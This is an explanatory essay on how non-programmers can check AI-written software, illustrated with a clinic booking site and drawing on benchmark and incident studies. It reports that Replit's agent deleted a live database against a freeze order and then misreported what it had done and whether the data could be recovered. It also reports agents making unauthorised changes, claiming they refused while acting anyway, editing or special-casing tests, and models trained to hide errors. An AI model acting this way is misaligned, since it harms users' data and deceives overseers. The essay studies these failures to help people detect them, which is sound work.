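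In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) describes a task involving Home Assistant, a program for controlling devices in the home. The program has a page that displays its error log, which can contain sensitive data. The original code served the log without the sign-in check, so anyone on the same network could read it. An owner who opened the page would have seen the log as intended. Of all the combinations of agent and model Endor Labs had tested, only Claude Code with Fable 5.1 wrote a secure version. Before changing anything, it read the code that handles sign-ins and found that files served this way bypass the check.

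Agents often stop before they have tested for security flaws. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared how a stronger and a weaker model worked on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. The weaker model was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the security risk behind the request. It tended to stop once the functional tests passed, so it accepted its own work on roughly the same evidence that a manager gets from a preview.

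An agent's report that it tested for security is weak evidence that its code is secure. Among the stronger model's working solutions, the correlation between testing for the relevant risk and actually being secure was only 0.2, compared with 0.47 for writing a relevant protection into the code. Many of the security tests that agents report also address a different risk from the one that matters.

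### Flaws that depend on an unstated rule

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, in which the agent writes a single function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Six recent models passed the functional tests in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure in 25.1% of them. Agents avoid some kinds of flaw much more often than others.

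The table gives the share of attempts that were both working and secure, for all six models together. The clinic examples are illustrations.

| Kind of flaw | What it could mean for the clinic | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Rare in the languages used for websites | 34.3% |
| Files and folders | An uploaded document overwrites one of the site's own files | 24.3% |
| Injection | The site treats text from a form as a command | 23.9% |
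| Access control | A patient opens another patient's record | 18.3% |
| Information exposure | A page sends the browser more data than it displays | 0.7% |

The last figure is one attempt out of 144. Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each protection requires. Checking the size of a block of memory is part of careful programming, and a good agent does it unasked. But the code doesn't contain the policy on which data a page may reveal, so someone has to think about who will use the site and what they should not learn.

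This is a problem for the clinic, because a booking site depends on policies of this kind. The manager knows the policies, which the agent lacks, and could write them into her request, such as that patients may see only their own records and that receptionists may not see medical notes. Wu and colleagues tested only a vaguer instruction, a single sentence asking for code that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of the four models tested, it raised the share of working and secure solutions by 15 to 21 percentage points, with hardly any loss of function. For the fourth, the share rose by about one point. Information exposure stayed near the bottom. A general reminder evidently doesn't supply the missing policy, and whether an explicit one would work better remains untested.

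Instructions helped less in the older SusVibes experiments. Telling agents which type of weakness the task involved raised security scores by about 3 points but lowered functional scores by up to 7. Newer models probably make better use of a warning, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

In one attempt examined by Wu and colleagues, the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild the part of an application that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own checks, expanded them from 27 to 33 after finding a bug with damaged archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the uploaded files with a general-purpose reader that executes instructions hidden in them. Two other models used the restricted version of the same reader and passed all the functional and security tests. Importing an ordinary archive looks the same with either version,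 so a demonstration of Kimi-K3's work could easily have been convincing.

Flaws can also spread through a project as agents add to it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) reports experiments in which agents wrote vulnerable code more often when the existing code was insecure. The effect was small for new web back ends, the part of a site that runs on the server, where insecure neighbouring applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4% on average. For C and C++ code that had to handle memory safely, the gap was 35.4%, though this came from only 20 pairs of tasks. If the clinic's records page has no access check and the manager later asks for an invoices page, the agent may copy the first page's design and leave out the check again, but the invoices page will look just as good as the records page.

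### Two exposed databases

Outsiders have found flaws of this kind in deployed applications built with AI. In many applications built with the coding tool Lovable, the visitor's browser fetches data directly from a hosted database, using a key that every visitor receives. This is a normal design, provided the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change.

Matt Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports a scan of 1,645 Lovable applications. In 170 of them, about 10%, access rules were missing or inadequate, and strangers could get at data such as e-mail addresses and secret keys for other services. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. Lovable disputes the flaw's entry in CVE, a public register of vulnerabilities, on the grounds that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application.

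The owner of such an application would have seen nothing wrong. When a user signed in, the page requested that user's rows from the database and displayed them. The flaw would have shown only in the response to a different query, which the page never sent. Lovable had added a security scan in April 2025, but according to Palmer it checked whether rules existed, not whether they worked, so an application with this flaw could still have passed.

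Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that drew wide attention in early 2026, had the same weakness. Its founder had announced that he hadn't written a single line of its code. *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), by Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz, describes how researchers browsing the site like ordinary users soon found a database key in the page's code. The database lacked the rules that should have limited what the key could do, so anyone could have read about 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, about 35,000 e-mail addresses, and private messages, and could have changed other people's posts.

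Moltbook's team secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, but it took several rounds of fixes. The first fix left some tables open, and for a while strangers could no longer read certain data but could still alter posts. The site kept showing its feed throughout, and the founder could not have told from the feed whether the database was open, partly secured or fully secured.

### What probing from outside can find

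Palmer and Nagli didn't need the applications' source code to find these flaws. The security tests in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues also work from outside. For each vulnerability, experts wrote a test that attacks the running program through connections any outsider could use and checks what happens. They rejected many of the older tests they started from because those tests inspected the text of the code, and a solution could sometimes pass by including the right comment.

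Many security flaws show up in a program's behaviour when someone enters the input that triggers them. A preview doesn't reveal them because the person trying it uses the program as a customer would. The manager's test with two trial patients is a small version of what a professional tester does, and it requires no knowledge of programming.

Other flaws are hard to see from outside. If the clinic's site stores passwords as plain text, signing in still works normally, and the weakness matters only when someone steals the database. An outsider also can't easily tell that the site keeps no record of who has looked at which file. The quick way to find either flaw is to look at the database or the code.

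In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner compared manual source code review with an automated tool that attacks a site from outside. They used both on nine versions of the same web application, each written by a different team of professional programmers. The review found 71 vulnerabilities and the tool found 39. Both methods found 19 of the same vulnerabilities, so the review missed 20 that the tool found. Because the tool was automated, the comparison doesn't show what a skilled person could have found from outside.

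*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), by Elder and colleagues, compares four ways of finding vulnerabilities in a large open-source medical records system: static analysis, an automated attack tool, and two kinds of manual testing from outside, one following a written plan and the other exploring freely. Static analysis found the most vulnerabilities, but free exploration found more severe ones. Each technique found some that the others missed. Per hour of work, manual testing did as well as the automated tools or better.

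That result is a reason for the clinic to pay someone to spend an afternoon trying to break into a copy of the site. A static analysis tool would be cheaper to run but may not help with the records page, because the rule that each patient may read only one record is specific to the clinic, and a tool without that information can't detect that the code fails to enforce it.

### Reviewers miss flaws too

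People overlook security flaws even when they read the code. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The developers knew to look for security flaws, which gave them a large advantage over a supervisor who skims a change because the preview looked fine.

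Several reviewers would find more flaws than one reviewer would, and the same seems to hold for models. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the best of six models solved 113 of the 450 tasks securely, but 198 tasks were solved securely by at least one of the six. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's work. Their experiment doesn't test this, because a model that writes secure code for a task may still miss the flaw in another model's code. None of the six solved the remaining 252 tasks securely, so there may also be many flaws that all current models share.

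Asking an agent about its own code takes little effort. In Vechev's experiments, agents that had to explain their choices recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in about 70% of cases. They had written it anyway, usually after following code elsewhere in the codebase. The figure doesn't include how often agents would report a flaw in code that has none, and a manager who can't read code would struggle to tell the real warnings from the false ones.

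Human review is expensive compared with generating the code. Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1's whole run on the benchmark cost $672 and produced 156 working solutions, 67 of them secure. The secure solutions look the same as the others on the surface, so someone has to review all 156. Assuming each review takes half an hour at $100 an hour, that comes to $7,800. Endor Labs sells an alternative to this kind of review, but the same calculation applies to any reviewer who has to read everything. The manager's test with two trial patients takes about five minutes, and for the records page it would probably be more reliable than a hurried reading of the code.

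## Hidden state: stored data, background jobs and swallowed errors

The clinic's manager can test the records page by requesting something the site should refuse, but no page shows her whether the nightly backup worked. The backup is part of the site's hidden state, meaning the stored data, permissions, settings and background jobs that affect the result but don't appear on screen. Missing access rules, as in Moltbook's database, are a fault in hidden state that does harm only when an outsider finds it. Other faults do harm even when everyone uses the site as intended.

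### Lost bookings, missing reminders and false free slots

Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete her trial bookings before the site opens. The agent deletes every booking without a payment, including 30 that patients made by phone for next month. The calendar opens on the current week, so the manager sees nothing unusual.

The site should also e-mail patients the day before their appointments. In March the password for the mail service expires, and from then on the background job that sends the reminders starts every evening but sends nothing. Patients who miss their appointments as a result rarely complain that they got no reminder.

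A swallowed error is one that the code catches and replaces with a plausible value. The site requests the day's bookings from the database to draw the calendar. If the database takes too long, the code uses an empty list instead. A day without bookings also produces an empty list, so the page shows every slot as free, and two patients can book the same one.

These faults leave different evidence. The deleted bookings stay missing, so the manager can find the loss later by comparing the database with an older copy. The only sign of the reminder program's fault is a missing e-mail, which nobody will notice unless they know it should exist. The false free slots disappear when the patient reloads the page, because the database then responds in time. After that, at most a line in a log remains, unless someone has booked a taken slot in the meantime.

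In the four-step model, the deletion stops at observation, while the reminder program and the nightly backup stop at execution. The faulty error handling usually stops at execution too, because the database is nearly always fast enough with only one visitor. Even if the empty list reaches the screen, the manager has no reason to doubt that Tuesday is quiet.

### A healthcare platform whose operator doesn't read the code

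*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a real platform that resembles the clinic's site. It handles a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. Its operator has no formal training in software and could not have built it alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and, where possible, checked her account against six months of project records.

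The operator had safeguards beyond a preview. One agent wrote the code, and a separate agent reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Each change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where she could try it herself. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data.

Staging worked well for behaviour she could see, because she could open a page, go through a task and judge whether it did what she wanted. The clearest failures were in backups, audits and monitoring, which she knew about only through reports from other software. Several backup monitors checked that intermediate events had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly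 attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted operations.

Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose 45 of a platform's 50 checks pass, for a rate of 90%. If the five failing checks crash before they report anything, the rate rises to 45 out of 45, or 100%, although the platform is no better. Printing the number of expected checks next to the rate would show that five results are missing.

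Monitors are the usual remedy for hidden state because they display what an operator would otherwise not see. But a monitor's green light is also visible output, so the operator still has to find out what the monitor checked.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with four outside security references, including a well-known list of common web vulnerabilities and the US rule on protecting health data. Nobody had consulted them while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%), a good result for an untrained operator. However, the references are public, so the AI models may have learned them in training. An item also counted as covered if it had a check, even one that didn't work, and this platform had backup monitors that didn't establish whether a backup existed.

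This is a single case. The operator helped create the platform and its supervision system, so her account may be too favourable. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults. The case shows that hidden failures can happen to a careful operator who already has tests, monitors and a second agent, but it can't show how common they are because Ferris and Bonilla give no count of faults.

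### Whether AI-written code swallows more errors

Programmers swallowed errors before they had AI, but Parris (2026) argues in *AIRA* that AI does it more. Parris proposes that people who rate an AI model's code penalise a crash more than a wrong result, so training on their ratings may favour code that keeps running even when its results are wrong. In Parris's example, a function tries to save some data. If saving fails, it writes a warning to the log and returns "ok" anyway.

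AIRA is a scanner that looks for such patterns without running the code. Parris used it on 955 files from changes attributed to AI agents and 955 files attributed to people, matched by programming language and size. It reported 415 serious findings in the AI files and 231 in the human files, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had more serious findings in all three languages tested.

The results for individual checks are less uniform.

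| What the scanner looked for | Failures in AI files | Failures in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught and suppressed | 263 | 185 |
| Safeguards relaxed outside the live system | 23 | 13 |
| Poor results presented as normal | 43 | 45 |
| Substitute values scattered through the code | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing there" and "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background tasks without supervision | 80 | 96 |

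Only the first of these rows shows a clear gap on a substantial number of cases. If training taught models to hide failure in general, most of the rows should show one. The clinic's empty list also fits the fifth row, since it can mean either a free day or a failed request. In that row, the AI files did no worse than the human ones, and for background tasks they did better.

The overall ratio of 1.8 is also less reliable than the number of files suggests, because the scanner counts every hit and a few files with many hits can shift the total. In Parris's smaller pilot, one file produced 22 of the 32 serious findings in the human TypeScript code. Parris gives no confidence interval for the ratio. Parris also matched files without regard to their purpose. Code that uses databases and payment services has more errors to catch than code that draws a button, so if agents wrote more of that code,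 a gap would appear even if they wrote no differently from people. Parris acknowledges that some flagged patterns are deliberate and harmless.

Parris also asked a language model to apply the same checks to three files. The scanner had marked 22 checks as failed, and the model marked 17 of those as passed. Parris takes this as a sign that AI also overlooks hidden failures when it reviews code. That follows only if the scanner was right, and Parris doesn't report any human review of those 22 results.

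The proposed cause remains untested. A direct test would compare code from the same model before and after training on human ratings, which Parris lists as future work. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that code attributed to AI suppresses errors somewhat more often than human code. The human code still had 185 failures in 955 files, so a programmer hired by the clinic might have left the same fault.

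### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database and then gave its owner, Jason Lemkin, false information about it. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a company that supports software entrepreneurs, had spent nine days building an application with the agent. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent got empty results from some queries, then ran a destructive command on the live data.

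80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's messages. In one, the agent said the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had happened since Lemkin last logged in. In another, it said it had run a database command without permission "because I panicked". The second message is a reason to look for the command in the logs, but it isn't good evidence of why the agent ran it, since a language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with the cause.

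The agent also falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data because it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr recovered the data, but wrote that the agent's claim had nearly prevented the recovery.

An empty database is fairly easy to notice, because any page that should list companies will be blank. Lemkin couldn't see what had emptied it or whether a copy survived, and at first he had only the agent's account of both. If the agent had deleted 12 of the 1,206 executive records, the pages would have looked normal and he might not have asked what had happened.

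SaaStr also admits its own mistake in never imagining that the preview and the live application shared one database. Anyone trying out a feature in the preview was therefore changing real records. Within 72 hours, Replit announced that it would separate the two, and its *Production Databases* now says that a published application gets its own database.

The separation protects the live data, but the preview no longer shows it. Publishing copies changes to the structure of the tables, but not triggers, which are rules that the database runs automatically when a record changes. Suppose a trigger in the clinic's development database frees the slot whenever a patient cancels. Cancelling works in the preview, but on the published site the trigger is missing and the slot stays blocked.

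### Comparing the final database with the right one

Researchers who test agents can get around misleading reports by ignoring what the agent says and examining the data it leaves behind. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of this method. An agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline and can look up and change records, while a language model plays the customer. Each task has exactly one correct outcome under the company's rules.

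The score is the product of two numbers, *r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output), each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's replies include the amounts 54.04 and 41.64, whatever else it says.

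AppWorld, another early benchmark of this kind, has 750 tasks in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Gmail and Spotify. According to *ProST* (2025), the final database must satisfy a list of conditions people wrote for each task. This allows more than one correct outcome. However, the list catches an unwanted change only if a condition covers it, while τ-bench's comparison of the whole database catches any difference.

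These benchmarks mostly test agents that work on records directly, so they apply more to the manager's request to delete her trial bookings than to building the site. One recent exception is UI-TAU Bench, from *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). In this benchmark, the agent writes a form for the user to fill in and then acts on the answers. The score depends on whether the final database is exactly right, so a form that looks perfect but saves the wrong date fails.

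*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 420 office tasks and scored each task twice. A language model judged from the record of the conversation whether the agent had achieved the expected outcome, and software compared the database with the correct one. With the best combination of model and tools, 85.5% of tasks passed the first check but only 76.4% passed both. So in about 9% of tasks, the conversation looked right but the data was wrong.

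In one such case, a user back from leave asked an agent to switch off an automatic e-mail reply. The agent found the right account, changed the setting and reported success, quoting the updated record. But it had stored "False" as text instead of the logical value *false*. The program treated any text as true, so the automatic reply stayed on.

An agent can also do everything the user asked but make other changes it had no permission to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls these changes collateral damage. For example, a user asks an agent to cancel one meeting, and it cancels the whole series. In 2,211 runs with 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

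That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as damage. On the clear requests the rate was 4.1%, which is the better figure for a manager who says exactly what she wants, though the models are from early 2026 and the tasks contained traps.

Later benchmarks routinely check for extra changes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records in 507 business cases with a correct version and reports duplicates and changes to unrelated records. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) separates the agent's action, its real effect and the agent's report of it. The distinction matters when a reply is inconclusive. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, an agent that retries may charge the patient twice.

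*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the idea to agents at work, by comparing the changes they save with an outcome approved beforehand. The clinic's manager could ask for something simpler, a list of how many records changed in each table. If the agent was meant to delete four trial bookings and the list shows 34 deleted, she can see the problem without reading code.

### How a check of the data can pass wrongly

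An agent can pass some of these checks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* tried this on τ-bench.

In that 2025 paper, an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund, and the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. If the task also doesn't require particular words in the reply, an agent that says nothing scores the same as one that refuses politely and accurately. Similarly, an unchanged database at the clinic could mean that the site correctly refused a late cancellation or that the cancel button is broken.

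A check can also miss changes because it examines too few fields. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compared an existing benchmark's whole database before and after each run. One task required agents to wait for a committee's approval before going ahead with a change to a computer system, but agents made unauthorised edits in 58 runs. The benchmark's own check failed all 37 runs in which the agent had altered the change's status, a field the check examined, but passed all 21 in which the agent had altered something else, such as the description or the closing notes. An edited note may do little harm, but the check would also have passed a serious change to the same fields.

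Khurdi's results also show why an agent's own report can't replace the comparison. In 12 of 16 runs, one older model, Llama 3.3 70B, made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused. Two other models did this in only 1 of their 16 damaging runs.

One clean run also proves little. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of this task, so a single trial would have shown no damage 84% of the time. A finished program usually does the same thing when someone repeats the same clicks, but an agent that works directly on the data can act differently each time it gets the same request. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

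Sometimes the reference version contains the same fault. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined the simulated tools in four benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, cancelling a flight doesn't release the seats, and the code includes a message stating this. The benchmark produces its reference database by running a reference solution through the same tool, so the seats are missing from both the reference database and the agent's, and the two match. Canedo's flight simulator test missed a fault in the same way, because it calculated the expected width with the faulty speed.

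An extreme case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent submits a new entry, the benchmark returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully" but stores nothing. Its developers disclosed this deliberate simplification in their paper, but the agent gets no indication of it. The grader then uses the success message as part of its evidence. Of the 300 tasks, 150 require a new entry, and the grader never checks the records for one. The score is still useful for showing whether the agent sent the right request, but it can't show that any record changed.

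A correct final database may not show how the agent produced it. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might process a return without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the shop's rules but produces the same data. For *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a person reviewed 16 selected runs without seeing the software's verdicts and agreed with it on 14. The software had accepted the other two, including one in which the customer had asked only for a receipt and the agent made another payment.

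### Breaking something on purpose

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test for a known failure, she had the failure recreated and confirmed that the test then failed. Researchers do the same when they plant faults in a program to evaluate its tests, but the method needs no research tools. It also works for monitors, backups and benchmark graders.

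In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026), researchers tested the 16 graders of a banking benchmark before testing any agent. They gave each grader the correct final state and several wrong ones, such as a payment to the wrong person, a wrong amount or no action at all. Four graders made at least one mistake. The researchers corrected the faulty graders they kept, then ran their experiment.

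Bellibatlu and colleagues planted defects to test their checker, and it missed most of them. In 29 of the 33 misses they analysed, the checker had a rule that covered the defect but never tried an input that would have exposed it. A list of rules, like the 69 covered items in the healthcare platform, is therefore weak evidence of what the checks will catch.

The clinic can try this on a copy of its site, with invented patients. To test the backup, someone deletes the copy's database and restores it from last night's file. To test the reminders, they change the mail password and see whether anyone gets a warning by the next morning. To test for the swallowed error, they switch off the database and open the calendar, which should show an error message. If the site is faulty, the calendar shows a day of free slots instead, and the manager can tell this is wrong because she knows the database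 is off.

Each trial tests only a failure that someone thought of. A monitor that detects a missing backup may still pass a half-complete one, so the clinic would need to test both. It should also run the monitors while everything is working, including during an unusually long job, because the automatic repair that disrupted the healthcare platform started when nothing was broken. Deliberately breaking things would not have revealed that fault.

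## Specification gaming: work shaped to pass the check

The clinic's backup job would fail in the same way whether the manager studied screenshots, read logs or never checked the site at all. The fault in the cancellation rule, however, depended on the check. The agent had read the three tests and wrote their expected answers into the code, so changing the tests would have changed the answers it wrote.

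Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when work satisfies the check without doing what the person wanted. A check may happen to catch an accidental fault, which arises independently of it, but gamed work reaches the manager because it passes. An agent may reason its way to a shortcut, but the same result can occur without anyone intending it, if the agent tries many versions and keeps one that passes, or if its training rewarded such versions.

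### How selection weakens a check

Suppose the manager gives an agent 100 small jobs. The agent can do 60 of them properly, and its work on those always looks right. Its attempts at the other 40 are all faulty, but each has a 30% chance of looking right in a preview. With one attempt per job, 60 good results and, on average, 12 faulty ones look right, so about 83% of what looks right is good.

Suppose the agent checks the preview itself and tries again whenever something looks wrong. After up to *n* independent attempts, a job it cannot do will look right with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

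| Attempts allowed | Jobs that look right | Of these, good | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 60 | 83% |
| 5 | 93 | 60 | 64% |
| 10 | 99 | 60 | 61% |

The agent is as good at its job in the last row as in the first, and the preview is the same. But nearly every job now passes, so a manager who sees a good-looking preview can put the chance that the work is good only slightly above the 60% she could have assumed without looking. A stricter check loses its value more slowly as attempts increase. If only 5% of faulty attempts looked right, the share of good work among the jobs that pass would fall from 97% with one attempt to 87% with five.

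Retries are less harmful than this if the agent uses them to repair its work, and they can raise the share of good results. Cursor's agent, for example, may well have fixed the program before recording its final video, but the viewer can't tell whether it did.

Selection also affects how likely each fault is to be noticed. The manager had a 16% chance of noticing the wrong takings, but that figure doesn't account for selection. If an agent had produced ten faulty versions of the office page and dropped those that looked wrong, the manager would probably be even less likely to notice the fault in the one that remained.

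### The hand in front of the ball

In a well-known early case from 2017, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged its movements on a screen. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the hand hovered in front of the ball, which fooled the observer into thinking it had grasped it. A second view from the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball.

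Rogero writes that simple learning programs like the hand's software found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced it because it scored well. This process doesn't require the software to have any notion of an observer. Hovering was presumably also easier to learn than grasping.

### Training on a partial view

Developers train language models in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pieces of a model's work, a second program learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the model towards work with a high predicted score. Theorists had assumed that the people saw everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what follows if those people see only part of it.

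In their model, *s* is the full sequence of events and *G*(*s*) is its true value to the person. The person sees only an observation, which *s* fully determines but which other sequences could also have produced. From it they form a belief about what probably happened, and they value the work at the average of *G* over that belief. Call this apparent value *G*obs(*s*). They prefer *s* to *s*′ with probability

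σ(β(*G*obs(*s*) − *G*obs(*s*′))),

where σ turns a difference into a probability, and β is larger the more consistently the person picks what looks better. The training method treats these choices as if the person had seen *s* itself. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns *G*obs instead of *G*, and so it favours whichever behaviour looks best.

Let *J* be the average true value of a way of behaving, and *J*obs its average apparent value. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which the person overestimates the results, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

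*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻.

Suppose the behaviour that looks best has a higher *J*obs but a lower *J* than the behaviour that is really best. Its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must then be larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation, because the model makes its results look better than they are. They call the decrease in underestimation overjustification, where the model gives up real value to make a good impression.

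### An assistant that hides its errors

Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the person sees only a log. It must install a driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. The driver alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the result is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the person dislikes not being told.

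After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver works, just as it would if the assistant had installed the driver and stopped. If the person thinks the two explanations are equally likely, they value this log at −2, the average of −5 and 1, and so prefer it to an honest error message at −4. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value |
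|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on this person's choices favours hiding errors, although showing them is better. If hiding a failure carries an extra penalty of *r*, hiding looks better whenever the person puts the probability that the log conceals a failure below 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1, they would need to be more than 83% sure of concealment before showing the failure looked better. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants, the behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

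In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant adds a long report that the person would rather not read. The installation succeeds half the time, and the report takes 1 off the value of a success. On average, installing quietly is worth 3, installing with the report 2.5, and skipping the installation 1. If the person is 90% confident that silence means success, skipping appears to be worth 5.5, so training favours an assistant that doesn't do the work. If they are only 10% confident, installing with the report looks best, and they get a report they didn't want.

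A working backup also shows nothing on the clinic's screen, so a manager who assumes it is there will give equal credit to an agent that never built one. If the manager has doubts, the agent may produce a polished status page, using effort it could have put into the backup.

The theorem doesn't establish how large either failure will be. It assumes that people make reasonable choices given what they believe, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. The model also leaves out anything the agent tells the person about its own work, such as a walkthrough or captions, which gives the agent another way to look good. But a manager's approval of a single website doesn't train anything unless the company later uses it as training data.

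Lang and colleagues also tried giving the training method information about what the person can see and believes. In three of four small simulations, this restored the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed. It can't always work. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the person's choices never reveal how much they would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements based on a partial view, which are easy to collect, with a few that are harder to collect, in which the person sees everything.

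### Wrong programs that pass the evaluator's tests

Lang and colleagues cite an experiment with real people as evidence of deceptive inflation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small language models on questions about long stories and on programming problems, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

For programming, the researchers recruited ten students who knew Python well. Each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. In a pilot, people in this position wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers trained the model to pass each problem's two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. The full set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether a program was correct.

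After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but the share of correct programs barely rose. They accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five tests. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so students depended more on their tests.

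On the story questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. They accepted wrong answers far more often after the model was trained. In one version of the experiment, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. For the story questions, the program that scored the answers never received the story. The model that wrote the answers received only a short excerpt, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. On those questions, it could only learn to sound right. When the researchers repeated one version with the full story and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and a higher score no longer meant less accurate answers.

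This makes the story results very weak evidence about ordinary training. The programming results are stronger. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training or repeat the study with people. The reward in the programming training was also openly a weak check, so the students' result is best read as an example of the pattern in the table above. Once training has selected programs for passing simple tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that a program is correct. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

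### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is hard to tell whether a coding agent has passed a test honestly or gamed it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, a clinic's instructions might require 48 hours' notice for a refund, while a test expects a refund with 47 hours' notice. A program that follows the instructions fails that test, so any program that passes has broken them.

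ImpossibleBench has two versions of each coding task, one with a single wrong test and one with two tests that contradict each other, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. On 349 repairs to real open-source projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. On short, self-contained problems with a single wrong test, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents mainly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote code that treated the tested case as an exception.

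How often agents gamed the tests depended heavily on the setup. When agents could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed, their average success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their gaming on contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero but also lowered honest performance. Letting agents stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

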